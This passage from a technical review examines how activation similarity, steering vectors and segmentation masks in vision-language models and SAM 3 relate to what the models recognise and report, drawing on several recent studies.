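The held-out emotion is not fully independent of the other five, because the six vectors were centred on their common mean and each one therefore lies in the space that the others span. Random vectors are a lenient control because they lack this property, which shuffling the emotion labels preserves. Xing and colleagues refitted the alignment for 500 shuffles and required the real score to be more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average. All 27 comparisons with AffectNet and the generated images passed, at 2.6 to 4.6 standard deviations. This is good evidence that these six emotions have similar relations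 in text and images, but it doesn't show that the alignment would work for a new emotion such as pride.

Results were weaker on RAF-DB than on AffectNet. The held-out cosine was 0.08 to 0.21, and only four of nine comparisons passed the shuffling test. Gemini's stories passed in all three models and Qwen3-Max's stories in none. The raw cosines did not show that RAF-DB was weaker, since they were similar for both datasets, at 0.15 to 0.26 for RAF-DB and 0.16 to 0.27 for AffectNet.

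Which emotions are closer together depends on the collection of faces. Disgust is closer to anger in AffectNet but to happiness in RAF-DB, and fear is closer to surprise in AffectNet but to anger in RAF-DB. All three models show the same arrangement for RAF-DB, so it isn't peculiar to one model. But they all processed the same photographs, so it could still be peculiar to this fairly small sample.

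### Story vectors that change how a model reads a face

For the steering test, Xing and colleagues showed each model faces that it had previously classified correctly and asked, "How does this person feel?" They added an emotion vector to every visual token at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model:

h′ = h + 0.5 × (average activation length) × v

They then measured how the log-probability of each emotion word changed. The table shows the results for AffectNet faces, with story vectors from the set of stories that Qwen3-VL wrote. The first column of numbers gives the average cosine between story vectors and image vectors. In each cell of the other columns, the first number is the change for the added emotion and the second is the average change for the other five.

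| Model | Cosine | Image vector | Story vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.25 | +4.96 / −1.43 | +4.77 / −1.09 | +0.19 / +0.24 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.24 | +2.19 / −0.52 | +1.88 / −0.36 | +0.11 / +0.11 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.20 | +1.29 / −0.19 | +1.20 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.02 |

A rise of 4.96 multiplies a word's probability by about 140, and a rise of 4.77 by about 120. Subtracting the vectors instead of adding them reversed the effects. The story vectors came from the same layer of the same model as the visual tokens, so they needed no alignment and had nearly the same effect as the image vectors, although the two kinds of vector point in quite different directions.

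The random vectors show that cosine is a poor measure of the effect of such a change. Adding a vector half as long as an activation and at right angles to it produces a new activation whose cosine with the old one is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, whether the added vector is an emotion vector or a random one. But in Qwen3-VL, the emotion vector multiplied the probability of the emotion word by about 140, while the random vector multiplied it by about 1.2.

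The later layers may use only the part that the two vectors share. For example, the vectors might each have length 1 and a component of 0.5 along a direction that those layers use to represent anger, with their remaining components orthogonal to each other. Their cosine would be only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but both would raise anger by the same amount. The remaining 75% of each vector's squared length could reflect the style of the stories or the lighting in the photographs.

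Another experiment supports this explanation. Xing and colleagues aligned the three models and averaged their vectors for each emotion over all seven sources. They then split each Qwen3-VL vector into a shared part, which lies in the space of these averages, and a remainder. The shared part raised the matching emotion slightly more than the whole vector did, and the remainder had very little effect.

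The cosine also failed to rank vectors by their effect. When Xing and colleagues moved image vectors from Ministral-3 into Qwen3-VL, the vectors had a cosine of about 0 with Qwen3-VL's own image vectors, and steering had almost no selective effect. Fitting a rotation between the two models on activations for 3,000 faces with neutral expressions raised the cosine to 0.70, and steering with the rotated vectors raised the matching emotion's log-probability by 4.11. Qwen3-VL's story vectors raised it by 4.77, although their cosine was only 0.25.

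A rotation fitted on 3,000 general photographs from ImageNet gave a cosine of 0.47 and an effect of 3.33. A cosine between two models can therefore be near 0 simply because they use different coordinates. Different coordinates can't explain the low cosines between text and images within one model, where both vectors use the same coordinates.

The relations between emotions didn't predict steering well either. On RAF-DB faces, where the held-out alignment was weakest, the story vectors raised the matching emotion in Qwen3-VL more than the image vectors did (6.07 versus 5.34).

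The steering test is limited because it measures only the probabilities of a few emotion words after one question. A story vector could make the answer "angry" more likely without changing which facial features the model detects. Xing and colleagues show continuations in which the model describes facial features that fit the added emotion, but these are selected examples. They also checked for unwanted changes and found that steering Qwen3-VL changed the predicted emotion for 47% of the RAF-DB images they evaluated and the predicted gender for only 2%. This shows that the vectors affect emotion selectively, but two vectors could both do so and still affect emotion in different ways.

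### What a model reports seeing

Story vectors can replace image vectors for emotions, but text vectors for objects failed a similar test. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model, could tell a concept added to its activations from something in the picture. They added vectors for 150 objects, such as "dog" and "pizza".

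The text vector for "dog" was the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about dog", minus the average for 50 other words. The visual vector was the average activation over the 256 visual tokens of a generated picture of a dog, minus the average for all 150 pictures. The text vector closest to each visual vector was for the same object in 4% of cases at layer 13, 33% at layer 37 and 67% at layer 53, compared with 0.7% expected by chance.

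In the steering test, the model usually saw a plain grey image. The prompt explained that an experimenter might inject a "thought", and asked for the main object in the image, whether there was an injected thought, and what it was. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added the vectors either to the visual tokens or to the positions where the model writes its answer. The table shows how often Gemma reported the object as visible, reported an injection, and correctly named the object as a thought without also reporting it as visible:

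| Vector and position | Object reported as visible | Injection reported | Object named only as a thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual vector, visual tokens, layer 5 | 62.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Visual vector, visual tokens, layer 21 | 46.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Text vector, answer positions, layer 37 | 22.7% | 44.7% | 34.7% |

Without any injection, Gemma reported a thought in only 0.3% of trials. A visual vector for "pizza" could therefore make the model report a pizza in a blank image without reporting anything unusual. A text vector in the visual tokens did not have this effect at any layer or strength Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested. At high strength, the text vector made the model report an injected thought about half the time, but random vectors did so equally often.

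Substitution in the other direction only partly worked. At layer 29, visual vectors in the answer positions led to correct thought reports in 6.7% of trials, about as often as text vectors did (5.3%). At layer 37, the rates were 4.7% for visual vectors and 34.7% for text vectors.

The visual and text vectors were most similar at layer 53, well past the layers where steering worked. Steering the visual tokens with visual vectors worked from layer 5 to layer 21 but not at layers 29 and 37. By replacing the visual tokens at different depths, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that the text positions take in the image information that matters for this task before layer 25. A researcher who chose the layer with the highest similarity would therefore be comparing visual tokens long after the model had used them.

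The effect also depended on the question. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added visual vectors for absent objects to 108 real photographs. When they asked the model for a caption, it mentioned the absent object 87% of the time, but never did with a random vector or the vector for a different object. When they asked whether the object was there (e.g. "Is there a pizza in the image?"), "yes" answers rose from 7% to only 12–19%, and unrelated and random vectors caused a similar rise. A test of equal answers that used only yes-or-no questions would have missed nearly all of the effect.

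Whether the model described an object as visible or as a thought depended on the prompt's wording. Injecting text vectors at the answer positions led the model to report a visible object in 23% of trials when the prompt stated that injected thoughts are separate from the image, and in 65% when it didn't. These reports are therefore better evidence of which concept a vector carries than of how the model represents that concept's source.

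### Why did text vectors work for emotions but not for objects?

Xing and colleagues recorded any change in the probability of an emotion word, while Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues counted a success only when the model named the object. If the model gives "pizza" a probability of 0.00001 for a blank image, multiplying that by 140 raises it to only 0.0014, so the model will almost certainly give another answer. Measuring the probabilities of object words would show whether the text vectors had an effect too small to change the model's answer.

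The two studies also computed their text vectors differently. Xing and colleagues averaged activations over many tokens in about 1,200 stories per emotion. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used one activation per object, taken at the end of a request to talk about it. That activation may mostly represent what the model is about to write, which would explain why it worked better in the answer positions than in the visual tokens. Their visual vectors came from one picture per object, so they were probably noisy, and noise lowers the share of correct nearest neighbours.

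The choice of model may matter, but it can't be the whole explanation. Xing and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 27B, using emotion vectors averaged over text and images from the other three models. Adding these vectors to the visual tokens at layer 41 still had an effect, although visual vectors for objects had stopped working by layer 29. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of vector in the same model with the same prompt and measure of success, so neither result settles whether text vectors can generally replace image vectors.

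### Similar activations with different meanings

The opposite failure is a high cosine between inputs that mean different things. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., 2024) collected pairs of images that CLIP's image encoder scores as nearly identical although people can easily see a difference, such as which way an animal is facing. Each pair had a cosine above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. Many vision-language models of the time did poorly on questions about the visible differences. Their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the pairs still show that images can have a high cosine despite obvious differences in content.

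CLIP's training is likely to produce similar embeddings for some images that differ visibly, because captions leave out details. A caption such as "a dog on a lawn" doesn't mention which way the dog is facing, so photographs of a dog facing left and a dog facing right can fit the same captions and end up with similar embeddings.

Even so, CLIP may be able to distinguish two images whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.95. Scaled to length 1, these embeddings are √(2 × 0.05), or about 0.32, apart, so a caption's cosine with one image can be up to 0.32 higher than with the other. At CLIP's low temperature, a far smaller difference is enough to favour one caption clearly. A model can tell the images apart only if the small difference between their embeddings lies along a direction that it uses.

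### Overlapping concepts and visual errors

Savietto and colleagues tested whether similar concept vectors lead to confusion errors. They computed vectors in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B for 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes, such as "red square". Combinations that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors than those that shared neither.

They first used steering to check that their vectors affect what the models report. In 300 trials with 60 photographs of coloured objects, they replaced the object's colour vector with that of another colour. With vectors made by averaging activations, the models reported the new colour in 85% to 96% of trials. With vectors from an ordinary probe, the success rate was 61% in InternVL and only 3.7% in the other two models. A direction that separates red images from blue ones can therefore fail to make the model report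 a red object as blue.

For the confusion test, Savietto and colleagues showed the models images with 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asked whether a particular combination, such as a purple heart, was present. For each image, they found the object whose vector was most similar to that of the purple heart. They grouped the images by this similarity and calculated the accuracy in each group. The correlations between similarity and accuracy were:

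| | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple heart present | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.97 |
| Purple heart absent | −0.83 | −0.88 | −0.69 |

Similar objects made the models more likely to miss the purple heart when it was present and to report it when it was absent, for example after seeing a purple star and a blue heart. The paper's conclusion gives the strength of the correlation with accuracy as above 0.83, but the correlation for Gemma was −0.69.

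These correlations are between group averages, so they overstate how well similarity predicts the answer for a single image. Averaging removes most of the variation between images with the same similarity, so a correlation of −0.9 across groups can occur even when the relation across individual images is weak.

The number of objects could also explain part of the trend. If the other objects are drawn at random from the 35 remaining combinations, ten of which share the heart's colour or shape, the chance of at least one such near match is 29% with one other object and 97% with ten. Crowded images therefore tend to have a higher maximum similarity, and they may be harder for other reasons. Comparing only images with the same number of objects would separate the effect of similarity from the effect of crowding.

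In a second experiment, Savietto and colleagues showed the models 4 to 12 labelled colours and asked which was closest to a target colour. They compared two predictors of the models' responses on individual trials, the cosine between concept vectors and the distance between hues on a colour wheel. The cosine was clearly better at predicting how confident the models were, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for hue distance. But it was hardly better at predicting which colour they chose, with correct predictions in 70% to 75% of trials, compared with 67% to 72% for hue distance.

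This is the best evidence here that cosine similarity can predict behaviour, but the conditions were favourable. The vectors represent simple visual features, come from synthetic images and are centred on one common baseline. Because they all come from images, the results don't show whether the cosine between a picture and a word would predict errors as well.

### When does similarity guarantee the same function?

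If two inputs produced identical activations at every position, the rest of the model would process them identically. A photograph and a word never produce identical activations, so a guarantee about the model's behavior is useful here only if it allows for some differences between them.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* gives such a guarantee for a restricted set of readouts (the ways later stages can use a representation), for example only linear maps. Two representations count as similar if maps from this set can turn each exactly into the other. They count as functionally similar on a task if an output stage that works for either one works equally well for the other once a map from the set has been applied to it.

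The guarantee holds if applying one map from the set after another gives a map that is also in the set. Suppose a rotation R turns every image vector v into the matching word vector w, so that w = Rv. If a readout u detects fruit from word vectors, then

u · w = u · (Rv) = (Rᵀu) · v

The readout Rᵀu therefore gives exactly the same score from the image vector. The same argument applies to every task that depends only on the input, so exact similarity guarantees equal function on all of them.

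Two representations can support a task equally well without being similar, because the task needs only some of the information in each. Suppose one representation of a photograph records the fruit and the background, and another records the fruit and the lighting. Both can be used to name the fruit perfectly, but neither can be used to fully reconstruct the other. If fruit, background and lighting vary equally and independently, each representation can explain only half of the variance in the other.

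The paper tested this on 58 image networks and 12,459 pairs of layers. It counted a pair as functionally similar if one layer's output stage kept more than 95% of its normal accuracy when given a mapped version of the other layer's representation. Nearly all pairs passed as the explained variance approached 100%, but many pairs with low explained variance passed too.

Functional similarity also depends on how detailed the task is. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes in 20 broader groups, it was almost always at least as high for the groups as for the classes. Similarly, a picture and a word might be interchangeable for deciding whether something is a fruit, but not for deciding which fruit it is. None of the tested networks was a transformer, so it is unclear how closely vision-language models follow this pattern.

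Braun and colleagues show that the hidden activations and the output of a two-layer linear network can each change without the other. Compensating changes to the weight matrices W₁ and W₂ alter the hidden activations but not the output. Changing only W₂ alters the output but not the hidden activations, so two networks with identical hidden activations can produce different outputs.

Robustness to noise in the weights limits this freedom, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs don't. With suitably scaled noise in the weights, the expected extra error grows with

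‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains the training inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of all squared entries. Take a network with two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that simply returns its input. If both matrices leave vectors unchanged, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4 and the two hidden activations have a cosine of 0. If W₁ moves (0, 1) to (3, 1), as in the earlier example, and W₂ undoes the change, the cosine rises to 0.95 and the sum to 11 + 11 = 22. A network under pressure to tolerate errors in its weights would avoid the second arrangement.

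Braun and colleagues also reshaped the hidden activations of a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, without changing the label it predicted for any training image.

These guarantees concern exact or nearly exact similarity across a whole set of inputs, usually after a fitted map. A raw cosine of 0.8 between one photograph and one word is a much weaker condition. To see how much weaker, take two activations of length 1 and a linear readout that answers "yes" if its dot product with the activation is positive. The readout vector also has length 1. If the cosine between the activations is c, both must get the same answer only when the readout's score for one of them is further from 0 than √(1 − c²):

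| Cosine between activations | Score that guarantees the same answer | Same answer from random readouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.04 | 99% |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 58% |

At a cosine of 0.999, nearly any clear "yes" for one activation is also a "yes" for the other. At 0.8, a "yes" for one guarantees a "yes" for the other only if the first has a score above 0.60, which few features reach in an activation that represents many things. In the crowded kitchen, for example, the apple direction had a cosine of only 0.23 with the activation, so another activation could have a cosine of 0.8 with that one and still get a "no" for the apple.

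The last column gives the average over readouts that point in random directions. At a cosine of 0.8, two vectors get the same answer from four out of five of these readouts. But a trained model's readouts aren't random, so two vectors can get the same answer much more or less often than the table shows. The story and face vectors in Qwen3-VL had a cosine of 0.25, close to the bottom of the table, but had nearly the same effect on the model's answers.

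## Does similarity agree with what a model segments as the concept?

Activation similarity and mask agreement can each be high when the other is low. Two phrases for different concepts can mark exactly the same pixels in a photograph, and a segmentation model can represent where a concept is without returning a mask for it. Masks still test whether the model finds the concept in the right place, which a single cosine similarity for a whole image can't do.

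### Counting pixels

Mask agreement, the shared area of two masks divided by the area they jointly cover, is also called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the phrase "apple" gives a mask of 5,000 pixels, "red fruit" gives one of 4,000, and the masks share 3,000 pixels. The union has 5,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 6,000 pixels, so the IoU is 3,000/6,000 = 0.5. IoU is a strict measure, as it is only 0.5 here even though three quarters of the smaller mask lies inside the larger one.

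Researchers can combine results across photographs by averaging the IoUs or by adding up the pixels before computing a single IoU. Suppose the regions segmented for two phrases match exactly in one photograph, covering a large apple of 10,000 pixels, but are separate in another, covering 100 pixels each. The average IoU is 0.5. Adding up the pixels first gives 10,000/10,200, or 0.98, because the apple has far more pixels than the regions in the other photograph.

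If neither phrase returns a mask, the IoU is 0/0. Counting these cases as perfect agreement would give a high score to any two phrases that never return a mask, so it's better to report these cases separately.

IoU can test whether a model treats two words alike, such as "sofa" and "couch", by comparing the masks it produces for each. It can also test, separately, whether high similarity falls on the object, by comparing a map of patch-to-concept cosines with the object's known outline.

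Turning a cosine map into a mask requires a threshold. Suppose an apple covers 32 of a photograph's 256 patches. The cosine with the word "apple" is 0.3 on 24 of the apple's patches, 0.1 on its other eight, 0.2 on 16 patches of a red cloth, and 0 everywhere else. Keeping patches above 0.25 gives an IoU of 24/32 = 0.75, a threshold of 0.15 gives 24/48 = 0.5, and a threshold of 0.05 gives 32/48 = 0.67. Picking the best threshold for each photograph requires knowing the correct mask, so researchers should set the threshold on other photographs.

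### Network Dissection

The comparison of internal maps with labelled regions goes back to *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which studied convolutional image networks. A unit in such a network produces one number at each position in the image. Bau and colleagues tested whether the positions where a unit is most active coincide with a concept:

1. Run the network on Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours.
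2. For each unit, find the value that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection.
3. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image and keep the region above that value.
4. Add up the intersections and the unions with a concept's labelled regions over all relevant images, then divide.

Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this threshold as surprisingly low. The threshold is low partly because a unit that marks few positions can't have a high IoU with a concept that covers many. If a concept covers 5% of all positions and a unit marks only 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed about 0.1 even when every marked position is correct. But a threshold of 0.04 also admits units whose regions mostly miss the concept. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds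 changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

The 2023 critique also points out that the method doesn't test whether removing a unit would change how the network handles the concept. Testing this requires an intervention such as steering.

Bau and colleagues also applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network. The number of distinct concepts detected by single units fell by 80%, although a network that undoes the rotation in its next step would give exactly the same outputs. The rotation also leaves every cosine between activations unchanged, so cosine similarity would not reveal the drop. The drop affects only single units, since a concept vector can point in any direction and would rotate with the activations, leaving its cosine map unchanged.

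The *CFM* method (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses such directions. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's patch vectors, and each feature's strength across the patches forms a heat map. It names each feature with the word whose text embedding has the highest cosine with the feature's direction. If the heat map for a feature named "turtle shell" covered the water, the cosine would have picked the wrong name. CFM first smooths the patch vectors over similar regions because CLIP's own are noisy, so a poor cosine map from raw CLIP patches may reflect noise rather than a missing concept.

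A similarity map can also be useful without matching the object's whole outline. *Reasoning to Attend* (2024) compares a special segmentation token with every image token. It then gives SAM, a segmentation model from Meta, the high-similarity positions as points to include and the low-similarity positions as points to exclude. The similarity map has to be right at only a few points, because SAM draws the outline.

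### From a phrase to a mask in SAM 3

The first SAM learned to outline objects without explicit training on their meaning. Its makers averaged its image vectors inside a mask and looked for similar masks in the same picture. In the three examples in *Segment Anything* (2023), the nearest matches had some similarity in shape and meaning, though an imperfect one. SAM 3 adds the phrase, which makes it possible to compare text similarity, internal similarity and mask agreement in one model. It works as follows:

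1. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of 72 × 72 vectors, and a text encoder turns the phrase into text vectors. The two encoders were first trained together on 5.4 billion image-text pairs.
2. A fusion encoder with six layers updates the image vectors with information from the phrase.
3. A decoder uses 200 trained vectors, called object queries, to propose objects. Each proposal has a box, a mask and a score for how well it matches the phrase.
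4. One further vector, the presence token, produces a single score for whether the phrase applies to anything in the image.
5. SAM 3 multiplies each object's match score by the presence score and keeps the objects with a product of at least 0.5.

SAM 3 keeps an apple with a match score of 0.9 if the presence score is 0.8, because the product is 0.72. If the presence score is 0.5, the product is 0.45 and SAM 3 drops the apple, even if its mask is perfect. A second output, the semantic path, marks all matching pixels without separating them into objects.

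Carion and colleagues separated recognition from localisation because recognition benefits from the context of the whole image, while localisation is a local task. In a test with shorter training runs, the presence token raised the correlation between predicted and true presence from 0.77 to 0.82 but lowered the localisation score from 65.4 to 63.4 out of 100. They also trained with hard negatives, which are phrases for things that are absent from the image but easy to confuse with what is there. Using 30 per image raised the presence correlation from 0.44 to 0.68 and hardly changed localisation.

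Internal similarity depends on where in the model researchers measure it. Before the fusion encoder, the image vectors don't depend on the phrase, so two runs on the same photograph have a cosine of exactly 1, even if one phrase is "sofa" and the other is "carburettor". After fusion, the cosine can stay high because both runs still share the photograph. A comparison of "sofa" with "couch" therefore needs a baseline from unrelated phrases on the same photograph.

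### Synonyms, kinds and parts

If SAM 3 made no mistakes, "sofa" and "couch" would give the same mask in every photograph. "Poodle" and "dog" would also give the same mask in photographs where every dog is a poodle, even though they are different concepts.

Adding other dogs reveals the difference. Suppose every dog covers 10,000 pixels, every car covers 20,000 pixels including 2,000 for its wheels, and every bicycle has 3,000 pixels of wheel. With perfect masks and the pixels added up over all photographs, the results are:

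| Phrases | Photographs | IoU | Share of first mask inside second | Share of second mask inside first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sofa", "couch" | 10 sofas | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "poodle", "dog" | 10 poodles | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "poodle", "dog" | 10 poodles, 30 other dogs | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| "wheel", "car" | 10 cars | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| "wheel", "car" | 10 cars, 10 bicycles | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The last two columns help distinguish a kind from a part, which the IoU alone does not. A poodle's mask always lies inside the mask for "dog", because a poodle is a kind of dog, whereas a wheel's mask lies inside the mask for "car" only when the wheel belongs to a car. If all the photographs showed cars, containment alone could not distinguish a part from a kind. The masks for single objects still can, because a poodle's mask covers the whole dog, while a wheel's mask covers only part of the car.

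Carion and colleagues use a related measure, intersection over minimum, to find nested objects. It divides the intersection by the size of the smaller mask, so a car and its wheels score 1 instead of 0.10.

The number of photographs matters as well as their variety. If two phrases should give different masks in 5% of relevant photographs, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including none of those photographs. With 60 photographs, the chance is about 5%. Fewer photographs are needed if they are chosen to separate the phrases, such as photographs of terriers for "dog" and "poodle".

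Some different concepts apply to the same things in every collection of images. In a standard example from philosophy, all creatures with a heart also have kidneys, so perfect masks for "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" would always agree.

SAM 3's training also directly encourages some of these patterns. For datasets with a fixed list of categories, Carion and colleagues sample synonyms as alternative prompts. They also ensure that an object labeled "canoe" counts as a "boat". Equal masks for "sofa" and "couch", or nested masks for "poodle" and "dog", may therefore reflect explicit training on these relations.

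The SAM 3 paper selects hard negatives using a form of mask agreement. For "gray Siamese cat", for example, it considers related phrases such as "tabby cat" and "Chihuahua". If SAM 3 returns a mask for one of these wrong phrases and the mask overlaps enough with the correct object, the phrase is kept for training. This treats mask agreement between different concepts as an error to correct, which makes sense only because annotators or other models check whether the phrase applies to the image.

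### Concepts without a definite outline

Masks work best for things with a visible boundary. Annotators for SAM 3 could reject phrases that don't pick out a set of objects, such as "blue", so the training data underrepresent such concepts. An emotion in a photograph may depend on a face, a posture and the lighting, with no single correct region. Low mask agreement for "sadness" would therefore be weak evidence that a model lacks the concept.

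Even when a phrase describes visible objects, people outline them differently. On SA-Co Gold, a benchmark with three annotators per phrase, Carion and colleagues estimate a human localisation score of 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.9 for SAM 3. An IoU below 1 between a cosine map and one annotator's outline is therefore normal.

An ambiguous phrase can also have more than one valid mask. SAM 3 tended to return several conflicting interpretations at once, so Carion and colleagues added two alternative outputs, which can each specialise in one interpretation, and a classifier that chooses between them. This reduced overlapping objects by 15%. Two phrases with nearly the same meaning could still produce different masks if the classifier chose a different interpretation for each.

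### Paraphrases and competing phrases

In *Calibrating Promptable Concept Segmentation via Paraphrase Consistency*, Shykula, Kohut and colleagues found that most of SAM 3's false detections on SA-Co Gold had scores between 0.2 and 0.6. To check detections with middling scores, they reran the model with a few paraphrases of the original phrase and kept a detection only if at least one paraphrase found the same region. For example, "apricot fruit" could confirm a detection for "apricot".

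This removed 35% of the false detections. Precision, the share of detections that are correct, rose by 8.1 percentage points, and the average IoU rose by 7.2 points. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.140 to 0.114. F1, which combines precision with the share of real objects found, rose by only 2.1 points. The method can only discard detections, so it may have discarded some correct ones too.

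Correct detections evidently persist across rewordings of the prompt more often than false ones do. Disagreement between paraphrases therefore often suggests that the object is absent, not that the phrases express different concepts. A study of concept identity should score photographs that contain the object separately from those that don't.

SAM 3 can also assign the same pixels to different concepts by mistake, because it produces a mask for each phrase independently. *CoCo-SAM3* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the masks for "sofa" and "towel" overlap. The paper also reports that synonyms can produce inconsistent masks.

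Their solution uses cosine similarity. They compare the vector at each position in an intermediate layer of the image encoder with the text embedding of every candidate phrase, and turn the cosines into shares π that add up to 1. The score of a phrase at a pixel is then

score = log(P / (1 − P)) + λ log π + z

Here P is SAM 3's probability that the pixel matches the phrase, z is the presence score before its conversion to a probability, and λ sets the weight of the cosines.

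Suppose a pixel shows a towel on a sofa. SAM 3 gives it a probability of 0.9 for "sofa" and 0.8 for "towel", and the cosines are 0.2 for "sofa" and 0.3 for "towel". The mask term is higher for "sofa" by 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81. The cosine is higher for "towel" by 0.1, so if the presence scores are equal, "towel" gets the higher total only if λ is above about 8. For synonyms, Chen and colleagues first combine the cosines of several phrases and divide them by a temperature, which can enlarge such differences.

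They report improvements on eight benchmarks without retraining SAM 3. This suggests that patch-to-text cosines can contain information about a concept that is missing from its mask. But the method also makes phrases compete for each pixel, which could improve results even if the cosines were fairly weak evidence.

### How similar are the phrases themselves?

Text similarity needs its own baseline because the vectors from SAM 3's text encoder occupy only part of the available space. In *SAM3-LiteText*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 404,796 different prompts from six sources, ranging from single nouns to descriptions of a person's clothes and position. The encoder outputs vectors of 256 numbers, but for a sample of 5,000 prompts, their effective rank, a measure of how many directions they spread over, was only 85.3.

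The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.06 for 256 dimensions. If the vectors vary evenly along only 85 directions, the standard deviation rises to about 0.11. A centred cosine of 0.2 between two phrases is then 1.8 standard deviations above chance instead of 3.2, so it is weak evidence that the phrases are related.

Zeng and colleagues also estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 16, meaning that the vectors lie near a possibly curved surface with about 16 independent directions of movement. The 1/√d rule doesn't apply to this number, because a curved surface can bend through many more than 16 dimensions of the surrounding space.

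At the text encoder's input, by contrast, the word vectors for the vocabulary in these prompts had an effective rank of 906 out of 1,024. The relative similarity of two phrases can therefore differ before and after the text encoder, so a study should state where it measures similarity.

Zeng and colleagues replaced SAM 3's text encoder with one that was 88% smaller and trained to be insensitive to word order. The model kept 98.1% of its performance, so most segmentation benchmarks evidently require little more than recognising the words. Good masks for short phrases are therefore weak evidence that a model would distinguish "a dog on a sofa" from "a sofa on a dog".

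### When an empty mask hides a concept

Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, tested SAM 3 without further training on phrases that go beyond object names. They measured the share of images in which it returned at least one object with a score of 0.5 or more. The median share was 99% for ordinary objects, parts and materials, and 91% for shadows, glass and mirrors. It was only 2% for "salient object" and "camouflaged object", and 0% for edges and skeletons (the centre lines of shapes).

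They then set the presence score to 1 and changed nothing else. They also measured the semantic path before the presence score affects it. The IoU with human labels on four of the test sets was:

| Phrase and test set | Images with a detection | Normal object masks | Presence score set to 1 | Semantic path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "camouflaged object", COD10K | 2% | 0.010 | 0.469 | 0.473 |
| "camouflaged object", CAMO | 12% | 0.066 | 0.461 | 0.492 |
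| "salient object", DUTS-TE | 2% | 0.002 | 0.398 | 0.424 |
| "salient object", PASCAL-S | 3% | 0.015 | 0.188 | 0.249 |

The model had computed regions that partly matched the labels, but a low presence score removed them. Wu, Liu and Zhen call this the presence veto. They found the same pattern in SAM 3.1.

The wording alone could cause this. On a test set of transparent objects, SAM 3 returned a detection for "glass" in 93% of images and for "see-through object" in 1%. The output of its semantic path had an IoU with the human labels of 0.878 for "glass" and 0.840 for "see-through object". In all 18 pairs the study compared, SAM 3 returned detections more often for the noun than for the descriptive phrase.

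These numbers imply that the two semantic masks were similar to each other. The quantity 1 − IoU behaves like a distance, so the distance between the masks can't exceed the sum of their distances to the human label:

1 − IoU(glass, see-through object) ≤ 0.122 + 0.160 = 0.282

Before the model applies the presence score, the masks for the two phrases have an IoU of at least 0.72. Afterward, in at least 92% of images, one phrase returns a mask and the other returns nothing, so the IoU in those images is 0. Researchers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the two phrases match, depending on whether they measure mask agreement before or after the presence score.

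The hidden regions may not be specific to the phrase. Every image in these test sets contains the concept, so a map that always marked the most prominent animal could score fairly well for "camouflaged object". Running an unrelated phrase with the presence score also set to 1 would show how much of the IoU depends on the phrase. Setting the score to 1 for every image isn't a general solution, because the model could no longer mark a concept as absent.

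*Queries Knew More Than We Thought* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe, 2026) finds a related problem in how models choose between candidate masks. SAM 3 and three other segmentation models could produce better masks than they normally return when the human label was used to choose the candidate. Part of that improvement is probably luck, because the label was used to pick the best of many candidates. But De la Jara and colleagues also trained a selector that doesn't see the label at test time, and it raised SAM 3's IoU by an average of 9.4 percentage points across eight domains. The model's own score for a candidate was only weakly related to the candidate's IoU.

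The opposite error also occurs. Wu, Liu and Zhen cite an earlier study, CAFE, which edited images so that a phrase no longer applied and found that SAM 3 often still returned an accurate mask. An accurate mask is therefore weak evidence that the model has recognised the right concept, just as an empty mask is weak evidence that the concept is missing from its activations.

### Masks as labels for concept vectors

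Researchers also use SAM 3's masks to choose which activations to estimate a concept from. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, did this with SDXL-Turbo, a text-to-image model. For each of 20 kinds of object, Baker generated images from prompts that placed it in different settings, such as a jungle, and prompted SAM 3 with the object's name to segment it. A patch counted as an example of the object if more than half of its pixels were inside the mask. The other patches in the same images were counterexamples.

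Comparing patches inside and outside the mask gives a better contrast than comparing whole images, because both kinds of patch come from the same picture, with the same prompt and style. Baker then looked for the smallest set of sparse autoencoder features that gave a linear classifier 95% of the accuracy it had with all features. The training and test patches came from different images, so the classifier could not use some patches from a picture to recognise others from the same picture.

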